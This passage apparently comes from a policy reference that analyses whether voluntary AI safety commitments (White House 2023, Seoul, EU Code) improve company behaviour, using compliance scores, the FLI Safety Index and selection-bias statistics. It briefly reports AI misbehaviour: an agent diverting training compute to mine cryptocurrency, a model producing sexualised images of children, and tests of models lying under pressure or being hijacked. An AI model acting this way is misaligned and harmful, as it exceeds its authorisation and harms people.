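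In Lenox's account, the largest companies, such as Dow and DuPont, had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that staying in and helping to improve it was worthwhile even if others shirked. Their presence helps explain why the label didn't collapse as it does in the ten-company example. It also means that a single programme can attract some of the best companies and many of the worst.

The mix of members can also change over time. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary agreements to improve environmental quality*, studied Climate Challenge, a programme that the US Department of Energy and electric utilities set up in the mid-1990s to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Utilities that joined near the start were more likely than late joiners to cooperate in substance rather than only symbolically. Delmas and Montes-Sancho attributed this to the different pressures on the two groups,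 and warned that symbolic members could endanger the whole programme.

An average over all members could hide this pattern. If early joiners make real cuts and latecomers make none, the average effect shrinks as the programme grows, even though the early joiners' cuts stay the same. AI agreements that add companies in waves, as the 2023 White House commitments did, could have the same problem.

By 2000, Responsible Care was moving towards outside verification. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article by one of the researchers, credits King and Lenox's work with a direct role in the programme's reform. Their findings therefore describe its lax early years, which are the closest match to an AI agreement that nobody checks.

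### Seoul signatories without a safety framework

Like early Responsible Care, the Seoul commitments let companies set their own targets and police themselves. But anyone can check whether the companies kept their promise to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025.

Many signatories published frameworks. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford wrote from the summit that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the UAE-based company G42 had all done so. Z.ai and Mistral had also signed in Seoul. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the summit, Z.ai still had no published framework, and the Institute was urging Mistral to publish a full one.

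These two companies got the benefit of signing without keeping the clearest promise in the text. That looks like moral hazard, but it is only weak evidence of adverse selection, which would require weak companies to have been more eager to sign than strong ones. Of the nine developers that the Institute graded, seven were original Seoul signatories, and five of those had published full frameworks. The two non-signatories, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had published none, so signatories as a group did better on this one measure.

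The comparison within China doesn't suggest adverse selection either. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul, seems to have been slightly better than the two Chinese developers that didn't, since the Institute described it as more transparent than its Chinese peers. Comparing companies from the same country removes one confounder, but three companies are too few to show much.

### Why Meta refused the EU Code and xAI signed one chapter

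Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also sided with a group of large European companies that wanted to delay the Act, and warned that overreach would hold back advanced AI in Europe.

Kaplan's complaint about scope contradicts the European Commission, which says the Code adds nothing to the law. Refusing to sign spared Meta some extra duties if he was right. If the Commission was right, Meta gave up the advantages of signing and gained little beyond the freedom to choose how to comply.

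Kaplan's statement didn't single out any safety measure, and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments and published its own framework five months earlier, so it wasn't against safety promises in general. A year after the refusal, the Future of Life Institute ranked Meta fourth of nine developers, behind three that had signed the Code but ahead of xAI and Mistral, which had signed at least its safety chapter.

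xAI took a different route at the end of July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter, but that the copyright provisions were overreach and that other parts of the Code and the Act would seriously harm innovation. Yet safety was hardly its strength. By mid-2026 the Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure that linked a breach of its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

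Adverse selection could partly explain why poor performers sign. The AI Office's leniency towards signatories in the first year was most useful to companies with the most left to fix, much as Responsible Care protected heavily polluting chemical companies. There is no direct evidence that this leniency influenced xAI.

A company's refusal is evidence about its safety only if the safety demands were the reason. A company that refuses because it would have to hire testers and pay for audits is probably below the standard, and when such companies stay out, selection bias favours the signatories. A company that refuses over copyright could be good or bad at safety. Such refusals make the comparison noisier, but they don't bias it unless companies that object to copyright rules also tend to be careless about safety.

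Legal risk could even keep careful companies out, because a company that means to keep its promises has more reason to worry about vague ones than a company that expects to ignore them. The effect of political objections is harder to predict. An American company might avoid the Code to stay on good terms with an administration that had attacked the Code, whatever the company's safety practices. If companies from one country face more of this pressure and also differ in safety for other reasons, home country becomes a confounder again.

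Companies can sign the Code's chapters separately, so their choices give some evidence of their motives. xAI objected to the copyright chapter but still signed the safety chapter. Meta could have done the same, so copyright alone can't explain its refusal. It must also have objected to the safety chapter, to the legal consequences of signing, or to endorsing any part of the Code. Its public statement is consistent with all three. But a company whose safety practices fell short would probably also prefer to talk about innovation and legal certainty.

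### Which way the bias runs

Selection on strong performance makes an agreement look better than it is, and adverse selection makes it look worse.

This rule applies to comparisons of levels, such as safety scores in a given year. Comparisons of improvement can reverse it, because weak performers often have easier fixes. King and Lenox found that a company one point dirtier than another tended to improve by about 0.13 points more over the following year. A programme full of dirty companies could therefore show high emissions but large reductions without having affected either, so King and Lenox adjusted for each company's emissions at the start of the year.

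Knowing the direction of the bias is useful even when nobody knows its size. The observed gap between signatories and non-signatories is an upper limit on the agreement's effect on signatories if they were stronger from the start, and a lower limit if they were weaker. Both limits assume that the agreement doesn't change what non-signatories do. The White House approached leading companies in 2023, so the gap for its commitments is more likely to be an upper limit. Companies from both ends of the Institute's ranking signed the Seoul commitments, and without a way to estimate how they would have behaved otherwise, the gap for those commitments can't safely be treated as either limit.

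## Scores under the 2023 White House commitments

No outside body was checking compliance with the 2023 White House commitments. Wang and colleagues did a partial check by scoring all 16 signatories on what each had published by 31 December 2024. The companies that signed first scored much higher than those that signed later, as self-selection would predict. But the early signatories differ from the others in so many ways that it is hard to tell why they scored higher.

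### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text, so wordier commitments count for more. For example, public reporting produced seven indicators, while rewards for outsiders who report flaws produced two. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count. For indicators about a particular model, Wang and colleagues used the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

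Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance agreement, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It would be about 0.51 if both scorers answered yes at the rate found in the final scores (a calculation made for this reference). The scorers disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so a lead of one or two points means little.

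A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate evidence that the company kept its promise, but it may still have done so. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company might have good reasons not to disclose, for example, how it protects its model weights.

A company can also earn a point despite weak implementation. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to find flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks to get past a model's safeguards. It also reported that OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave all four companies the point for covering AI systems in these programmes. Some of the programmes may have changed between the two assessments, but a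 yes-or-no score doesn't distinguish narrow programmes from broad ones.

### The results

Scores averaged 53.3% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. The last column of the table shows how many points each company received for indicators that did not apply to it, as counted for this reference.

| Company | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member | Indicators met, of 30 | Score | Points for indicators that did not apply |
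|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 25 | 83.3% | 0 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 24 | 80.0% | 4 |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 23 | 76.7% | 0 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 22 | 73.3% | 0 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% | 1 |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% | 0 |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 16 | 53.3% | 4 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% | 4 |
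| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% | 4 |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 14 | 46.7% | 7 |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 13 | 43.3% | 4 |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 12 | 40.0% | 4 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% | 4 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 4 | 13.3% | 0 |

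Some of these figures differ from those in the final version of the paper, which is internally inconsistent. The average is 54% in its abstract but 53.3% in its text, and the lower figure matches the 256 points awarded. Palantir and Scale AI both have 36.7% in its list of company scores, but 46.7% and 40.0% in the longer version's indicator-by-indicator scores. Only the longer version's figures reproduce the group averages that Wang and colleagues report. Scale AI's extra point is doubtful, though, because the company hadn't earned it according to the longer version's notes.

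Palantir is also the reason the paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% and 22.9%. Wang and colleagues gave it all three points on this commitment by default because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models (the most capable ones). The average is 22.9% with those points and 16.7% without them. The lower figure better reflects what companies disclosed, and it fits the paper's statements that eleven companies scored zero on this commitment and none got full marks.

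### Early signing and the Frontier Model Forum

Wang and colleagues report that scores correlate with signing date and with membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced AI. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. The Forum's six members averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten signatories, and its lowest-scoring members scored 13 percentage points higher than IBM, the highest-scoring signatory outside it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

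The July companies had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues doubted that the extra time explained the July companies' lead, since the September companies had also had more than 15 months. They suggested instead that "the first cohort's business practices better align with the commitments". This selection hypothesis could mean that the July companies were more careful, or only that the commitments suited their business better. The second reading is plausible because officials had consulted technology leaders on the terms before the September companies signed.

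The two correlations are almost the same fact, as a breakdown calculated for this reference shows.

| | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 6 companies, average 74.4% | 1 company (Inflection), 36.7% |
| Signed later | None | 9 companies, average 41.1% |

Inflection is the only July signatory outside the Forum, and it scored below the September average. No later signatory belonged to the Forum. A regression that included both factors would associate Forum membership with a score about 38 points higher and early signing with a score 4 points lower, but both estimates would depend entirely on Inflection's score.

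Inflection is a poor test case because Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. By the end of that year it was a very different business from the one that had signed. It told FedScoop in late 2024 that its commitments remained in place (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*), but it had far fewer people to carry them out. Its low score is slight evidence that signing early was not enough to produce a high one, but it can't establish that Forum membership was what mattered.

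### What Forum membership reflects

The Frontier Model Forum selects its members partly on safety. According to its *Membership* page, members must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. They must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have review processes that could delay a release, and support safety research. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announcement set out similar but vaguer conditions when the Forum began. A company that meets these conditions has already done some of what the White House asked for, so it should score well whether or not joining the Forum changed its behavior.

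However, admission to the Frontier Model Forum isn't independent proof of good practice. The four founders wrote the conditions they met, and members fund the organisation. The Forum said that Amazon and Meta had to show a track record of building safety measures into their development process, but its announcement didn't describe the evidence.

Membership may also have raised scores directly. Wang and colleagues note that the Forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. Every member also automatically earned two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, members would average 72.6% and the other companies 42.1%, according to a calculation made for this report. The gap would shrink from about 34 percentage points to 30, so the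 automatic points explain only a little of it.

The founders averaged 78.3%, and Amazon and Meta scored 66.7% each. The founders should be ahead if membership gradually improves a company's practices, because they had been members for longer. They should also be ahead if the companies most committed to safety were the ones that started the Forum.

### Points for indicators that did not apply

The other companies would have scored even lower without points for indicators that didn't apply to them. Eight signatories, including Anthropic, had flagship models that produced no images or audio, and Wang and colleagues gave each of them all four points for watermarking. Amazon got one of the four because its model produced no audio. Apple offered image generation and got none of the four. Its score would have doubled if it had offered no image or audio generation.

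Of the 256 points, 36 were for indicators that did not apply, and 31 of those went to companies outside the Forum. If each company is scored only on the indicators that applied to it, Forum members average 73.7% and the others 34.0%, by this reference's calculation, and the gap grows to about 40 percentage points. Also removing the two indicators that members met automatically reduces the gap to about 37. The scoring rules therefore don't explain the Forum's lead.

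### Frontier models, size and country

The gap between members and other companies varies a lot by commitment. These averages were calculated for this report from the published scores and include the default points.

| Commitment | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models by trying to make them misbehave | 67% | 17% |
| Sharing information about risks | 83% | 35% |
| Securing model weights | 44% | 10% |
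| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 75% | 10% |
| Watermarking and tracing AI-generated content | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 81% | 54% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 43% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |

Members score higher than non-members on every commitment, with the largest gaps on rewarding outsiders and testing models. Companies earned eight points for model weight security by providing evidence, and all eight went to members. These practices matter most to companies that build powerful models of their own, so building such models is a likely confounder.

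Five of the six Forum members met the indicator on safety evaluations, and no other company did. To count, an evaluation had to cover severe risks, such as help with making weapons. Wang and colleagues found that Cohere, IBM and Nvidia had published safety evaluations, but none that covered those risks. A company whose models are well behind the leaders has less reason to test whether they could help someone build a biological weapon, but it may still be careful about the risks its own products pose.

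The commitments fitted some signatories badly. Wang and colleagues scored Palantir on its software platform and Scale AI on Donovan, a product for military and intelligence planning. They criticised the White House for asking nearly the same things of companies with such different businesses. A low score for one of these companies could reflect poor safety practices or a badly targeted agreement.

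Company size seems to explain little of the difference in scores. Four of the six Forum members are among the world's largest technology companies, but so are Apple, which came last, and Nvidia, which scored 50%. OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest with far fewer staff than Google or Microsoft. Size may still help a company document its work, but 16 companies are too few to separate that effect from other factors. Home country explains even less, because all the signatories are American except Cohere, which is Canadian, and Stability AI, which is British.

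### A different ranking on transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Forum members don't score well simply because they publish more about everything. The index, which two of the same researchers worked on, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. The five Forum members in the index all came in the middle. IBM, which signed the White House commitments in September 2023 and isn't a Forum member, came first with 95 out of 100.

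Part of IBM's lead may come from the effort it put into preparing its own report for the index. Companies that prepared their own reports tended to score considerably higher, but the researchers had to gather Anthropic's information themselves. The index also scored companies a year later than the White House study, and on different questions.

The first edition of the index came out in October 2023, about three months after the first companies signed. Wan and colleagues recall that Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI scored well above its average, Google, Anthropic and Cohere scored close to it, and Amazon and Inflection scored well below. The July signatories were spread across the whole range, and Stability AI, which signed in September, was in the top group. The July signatories don't seem to have been more open in general when they signed. This is some evidence that their later lead is specific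 to the safety practices the White House asked about, though it doesn't show when they adopted those practices.

### No non-signatories and no earlier scores

Wang and colleagues measured how far signatories had publicly shown that they kept their promises. Like any compliance rate, their scores can't show how the agreement affected signatories. All 16 companies signed, so there is no comparison group. Comparing the July signatories with the September ones doesn't solve this, because both groups had signed more than a year before they were scored.

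A comparison group would be fairly easy to add, because the scoring needs only public documents and Wang and colleagues have released their criteria. xAI is an obvious candidate, though it may not have chosen to stay out. FedScoop reported that nobody had publicly identified it as a signatory and that it was unclear whether the White House had asked it to sign.

The study also has no baseline, and the researchers' search for evidence went back to the start of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed. Wang and colleagues also used even older evidence. They gave Meta two points for helping with society's greatest challenges, citing company pages from 2022 about a climate partnership and a training programme. Their source for Salesforce's point on protecting children dates from 2019. The agreement can't have caused Meta or Salesforce to start this work, although it might have encouraged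 them to continue it.

Other points probably also reflect things companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 earned the point for describing what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since customers want to know. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Both companies made these agreements after signing the commitments, so the commitments are more likely to have had an effect here. But the Institute didn't exist when they signed, so its creation could explain the change just as well.

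## What safety scores measure and how signing enters them

Unlike the White House study, the AI Safety Index grades both companies that signed the main agreements and companies that didn't. But a company can earn credit on the Index for signing and for publishing the kinds of documents that signatories promise to publish.

### How the Index is built

The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies in its Summer 2026 edition mainly by their models' rankings on a public leaderboard that April. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral is the only European one.

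The Institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The evidence came from company documents, news reports, outside tests and a survey sent to each company.

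Seven reviewers then gave letter grades, which the Institute converted to numbers from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, using written standards but no fixed weights for the indicators. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains, so each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within a domain, a governance indicator would count two and a half times as much as an information-sharing indicator.

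Leaving the weights open lets an expert ignore an uninformative indicator, but it also means nobody can calculate exactly how much a signature added to a company's score. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed, and small differences in score mean little. The grading sheets also named the companies and listed what each had signed, so a reviewer impressed by a signature could have graded that company more generously in other domains.

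### Scores and signatures

The Future of Life Institute counts participation in three agreements as indicators: the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and the G7 reporting framework. The table also shows whether each company joined the 2023 White House commitments, which are not an indicator, and whether it answered the Institute's survey.

| Company | Score | EU Code | Seoul | G7 report | White House 2023 | Answered survey |
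|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | No | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | No | No | No |
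| Mistral | 0.33 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The four companies that signed the whole EU Code average 1.82 and the other five average 0.84, a gap of 0.98. The gap is 0.78 for Seoul, 1.43 for the White House commitments and 1.56 for the G7 framework. All averages and gaps in this section were calculated for this reference.

These gaps aren't larger for stricter agreements. The G7 framework is the least demanding of the four agreements but has the largest gap, because only the three top scorers filed reports. Answering the framework's questions publicly also helps a company score well on the Index. The White House gap partly reflects which companies the government approached.

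"No" can also be misleading for the Chinese companies, because it covers only the agreements compared here. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all signed a separate set of safety commitments published by a Chinese state research institute.

### How unusual the EU gap is

If signing had nothing to do with scores, a gap at least as large as the actual 0.98 would turn up 4.8% of the time. There are 126 ways to pick four companies out of nine, and 6 of them produce a gap that large.

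Each of those six groups consists of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and one other company. The real group includes Mistral, which has the lowest score, so that group has the smallest gap of the six. The 4.8% therefore reflects only that the three highest scorers all signed.

The result also depends on how xAI is classified. Because it signed only the safety chapter, either label is defensible. If it counts as a signatory, the gap shrinks to 0.70, and 15 of the 126 possible groups of five (11.9%) have a gap at least that large. Researchers often treat 5% as the threshold for a notable result, and this one meets it only if xAI counts as a non-signatory. Even then, it misses the threshold if equally large gaps in favour of non-signatories are included, which raises the original figure to 12 in 126 (9.5%).

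Statisticians call this kind of calculation a permutation test. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, distinguish it from a randomization test, which looks similar but has a different basis. Their main example is an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which a woman tasted eight cups of tea and tried to identify the four in which the milk was poured first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups, so someone who couldn't taste the difference would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right. That holds even if she has a favourite pattern of guesses, because the experimenter put the cups in random order.

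AI companies chose whether to sign the EU Code rather than being assigned at random. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) distinguishes randomization, a physical action, from permutation, a step in a calculation. Shuffling the nine companies' signatory labels is permutation, so it can't make up for the lack of random assignment.

Hemerik and Goeman describe the permutation test as based instead on random sampling from populations, but the Institute didn't pick its nine companies at random either. The 4.8% is best read as a description of how closely signing and scores are associated in this small group, not as the probability that the Code had no effect.

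The test measures only whether signing and scores are related, so even a much smaller percentage wouldn't explain why they are. They would be related if good companies chose to sign, if signing improved companies, or if the Index rewarded signatures.

### Signatures inside the score

The last of these possibilities is partly true by design. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators measure participation in voluntary initiatives. Three cover participation in the agreements, one covers whether a company answered the Institute's own survey, and one covers whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

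A rough calculation shows how much signing could affect the scores. Suppose reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally and gave full marks for each agreement a company had joined. The four full EU signatories joined an average of 2.75 of the three agreements, and the other five companies joined 0.6, ignoring xAI's partial signature. That difference would add about 0.92 points to the information-sharing score but only 0.15 to the overall score, because the domain counts for a sixth, so most of the 0.98 gap would remain. The effect would be larger if reviewers gave signatures more weight.

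The domain grades provide another check. If signatures were producing the gap, it should be large in information sharing and small elsewhere.

| Domain | Four full EU signatories | Other five | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 2.35 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Risk assessment | 1.73 | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.68 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
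| Existential safety | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Current harms | 1.68 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Information sharing has the largest gap, but the gap in risk assessment, which doesn't count signatures, is almost as large. Leaving out information sharing lowers the average gap across domains only from 1.08 to 1.03. Counting signatures in the scores therefore inflates the link between signing and scores but doesn't fully account for it.

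These figures are rougher than the overall scores because the Institute publishes only letter grades for the domains. It seems to round down, since OpenAI's overall 2.28 appears as a C in the scorecard although a C+ is worth 2.3. An F could then stand for any score from 0 to 0.69. Mistral's six letter grades average 0.12, well below its published score of 0.33, so gaps calculated from the letters look somewhat larger than they are.

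Signing also enters the safety frameworks domain, though less directly. For the four companies with no published framework, the grading sheets instead listed the pledges they had signed. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had signed the Chinese ones. The Institute says that these companies' scores rose only because they had signed, and one reviewer dismissed the pledges as "generic and used only as a reference". Three of the four had not signed the EU Code, so any credit they got probably slightly narrowed the score gap between the Code's signers and non-signers.

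Reviewers also had the EU Code as a reference, because the grading sheets quoted any measure in it that matched an indicator. For example, the sheets on system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model) included the Code's requirement that signatories report these prompts. The Institute told reviewers that such material was context and did not set the grades. It also added American state laws to this edition, so the comparison depends less on the Code.

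Using the Code as a reference is a milder problem than awarding points for a signature, because a company that starts following the Code has changed its behavior, and a good index should reflect that. But an index based on the same ideas as an agreement will miss any harm the agreement does by drawing effort away from other safety work.

### Mistral and Meta

Mistral signed the EU Code and came last, while Meta refused it and came fourth. Mistral affects the comparison much more than Meta does. Without Mistral, the three remaining signatories would average 2.32 and the EU gap would be 1.48 instead of 0.98. The Institute's choice to include Mistral, which wasn't in the previous edition of the Index, thus reduced the apparent benefit of signing by half a point. If Meta had signed and kept the same score, the gap would have been 1.00.

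Mistral's low score could partly reflect how little it publishes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because its models also did badly on tests that outsiders ran. On HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford University that includes harmful requests and attempts to get around safeguards, Mistral's model scored 0.67 out of 1, the lowest of the eight companies with results. The Future of Life Institute urged Mistral to improve its benchmark performance.

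Meta ranked fourth, but its score of 1.32 was only a D+, 0.69 points behind Google DeepMind and 0.44 ahead of Z.ai. Although Meta refused to sign the Code, it still gave the reviewers plenty of material. It had a detailed safety framework, updated in April 2026, and it answered the survey.

### Disclosure bias

Suppose two companies each follow 20 of 30 good practices, but one publishes evidence of all 20 and the other of only 8. An index based on published evidence scores them 20 and 8, although they are equally careful. If the more open company is also more likely to sign agreements, signatories will look safer even when they aren't. This disclosure bias matters here because all three agreements counted by the Index call for companies to disclose information.

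Signing can also increase disclosure. If the second company signs an agreement and publishes evidence of six more practices it already followed, its score rises from 8 to 14. A study with an ideal comparison group would detect this effect of the agreement, but the company has only changed what outsiders know, and its models are no safer than before. Publication may lead to safer practices later by exposing weak ones to criticism, but the score rises straight away.

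The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It left out how much companies invest in protecting their model weights because companies rarely disclose this.

A company can lose many points on whistleblowing by not disclosing its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs, while Meta and Google DeepMind had shared details through the survey or published related material. These four scored between 6 and 10 on protections specific to AI safety, and the other five all scored zero. Some of the five may have internal policies that nobody outside has seen. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported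 retaliation there.

Scores differ even more by whether a company answered the survey than by whether it signed the EU Code. The five companies that answered took the top five places and averaged 1.83, against 0.58 for the rest, a gap of 1.25. Answering counted as an indicator and also gave reviewers evidence they wouldn't otherwise have had. But companies with good practices have more reason to answer, so the gap doesn't only reflect credit for openness. The Future of Life Institute wants the Index to create "reputational pressure", and companies that care about that pressure have a reason both to cooperate and to improve.

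The bias is worse for Chinese companies. They must carry out security assessments and file information about their algorithms with regulators, who can fine them or suspend their services. A company that deals mainly with a regulator has less need to explain itself in public. The Institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer, but reviewers couldn't learn from it what a particular company does. The Institute also says that these rules may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments.

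The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure directly, so it can show whether signatories to the EU Code are more open. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies out of 100 and found that signatories, counting xAI, averaged 11.2 points more than non-signatories. Most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models and what happens after release. Without IBM, which scored 95, the gap falls to about 4 points. Type of business may also explain part of the gap, because companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently more open, and three of the four in the index (IBM, Writer and Amazon) had signed the Code.

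Disclosure bias threatens the Safety Index comparison more than the points for signing do. Signing earns no points in the risk assessment domain, which is meant to judge tests that companies have actually carried out, so those points can't explain the gap of 1.33 there. But reviewers learned about most of those tests from the companies' own reports, and they had almost nothing to assess for the weakest companies. The gap may therefore reflect differences in what companies disclosed rather than in what they tested.

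### Outcomes that don't depend on disclosure

A better outcome would be one that outsiders can measure without a company's cooperation. The current harms domain comes closest, since it includes four sets of tests run on the companies' models. It also has the smallest gap between EU signatories and the rest, and the gap is even smaller on the test results alone. The table below leaves out Meta, which had no results on any of the four sets.

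| Tests | Better result | Four full EU signatories | Four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Higher | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench | Higher | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| TrustLLM | Higher | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard | Lower | 51.0 | 54.5 |

AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies. TrustLLM covers qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The dashboard combines six tests, including tests of whether a model lies under pressure and whether attackers can hijack it while it works as an agent.

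Signatories are ahead only on the dashboard, and only slightly. Two of Google DeepMind's figures look doubtful. Its HELM average matches its component scores only if one leaves out a zero on a test of social bias, and its AIR-Bench average is lower than all four of its component scores. Correcting either figure wouldn't put the signatories ahead.

Mistral again lowers the signatories' scores. Without it, they lead on all four measures, but by only about 0.01 on TrustLLM and 0.02 on AIR-Bench. Alibaba, which signed none of the agreements in the earlier table, had the best HELM result, at 0.98.

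These results weaken but don't refute the claim that signatories have safer models. Reviewers described passing such tests as "basic functionality", and a test that most models pass can't separate good companies from excellent ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models do well on safety tests under normal conditions but do worse when people deliberately attack them. The dashboard's test of attacks on agents shows a clear difference. Signatories averaged 61, and the three non-signatories with results averaged 86 (lower is better). But this is one of six tests, and the two groups scored almost the same on the test of lying under pressure.

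The tests also don't account for changes users make to a model. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their best models without tamper-resistant safeguards, so users can remove the behaviour the score was based on. If they do, tests of the original model will overstate how safe it is in use.

Counting real incidents instead would reverse the disclosure bias, because it would penalise companies for reporting their own. Some incidents do come to light without the company's help. Outside researchers estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. But Anthropic itself reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for cyberattacks, and researchers at Alibaba described in their own paper how an agent had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training.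 Greater openness may also be why Responsible Care's members looked dirtier than other chemical companies.

Incident counts also depend on which incidents get reported. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but Stanford HAI says the database's coverage is skewed towards English-language media and highly visible cases. That would tend to make Chinese companies look safer. Popular products also have more chances to cause harm, so a fair comparison would need incidents per user or per conversation.

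The closest equivalent to the emissions data in the Responsible Care study would be the incident reports that the law requires from every large developer. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and New York allows 72 hours. Both laws apply whether or not a company has signed a voluntary agreement. If the states published the reports by company, researchers could use them to compare signatories with other companies. But serious incidents may be too rare for a comparison of nine companies, and a company that monitors its models carefully will find more to report.

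## Comparing similar firms and modelling the decision to join

Even a perfect measure of safety wouldn't show what signatories would have done without an agreement. Researchers who study treaties and pollution programmes have several ways to estimate this counterfactual, but each relies on an assumption they can't fully test with the data.

### Regression and matching

Regression and matching both compare signatories with similar non-signatories. A regression predicts each company's safety score from whether it signed and from measured features, such as size and home country, to estimate how much scores differ between signatories and non-signatories with the same features. Matching pairs each signatory with a similar non-signatory and averages the differences within the pairs. Close matches on many features are rare, so researchers often match on the propensity score, the estimated probability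 that a company with those features signs.

The features used to match companies should date from before the agreement. If signing leads a company to hire safety staff, pairing it with a non-signatory whose safety team is now equally large hides part of the agreement's effect.

Both methods assume that the measured features capture everything that affects both signing and safety. This assumption fails if companies differ in an unmeasured commitment to safety. Suppose eight companies are the same size and come from the same country. Four have leaders who care a lot about safety, and these companies score 70 on safety. The other four score 50, and signing doesn't change any company's score. If three of the committed companies and one of the others sign, signatories average 65 and non-signatories 55. Matching on size and country wouldn't reduce this 10-point gap, because all eight companies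 already match.

### Modelling the decision to sign

Selection models, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, try to correct for these unmeasured differences. The two-step version starts with an equation for joining:

**A company signs if wγ + u > 0**

Here *w* stands for the company's measured features, *γ* for the weight each one carries, and *u* for every unmeasured influence on signing. A second equation describes the safety score:

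**Y = xβ + δS + ε**

*S* is 1 for signatories and 0 for other companies, so *δ* is the effect of signing. The measured features in *x* have weights *β*, and *ε* covers every unmeasured influence on the score. If *u* and *ε* are correlated, an ordinary regression estimate of *δ* includes part of *ε* as well as the effect of signing.

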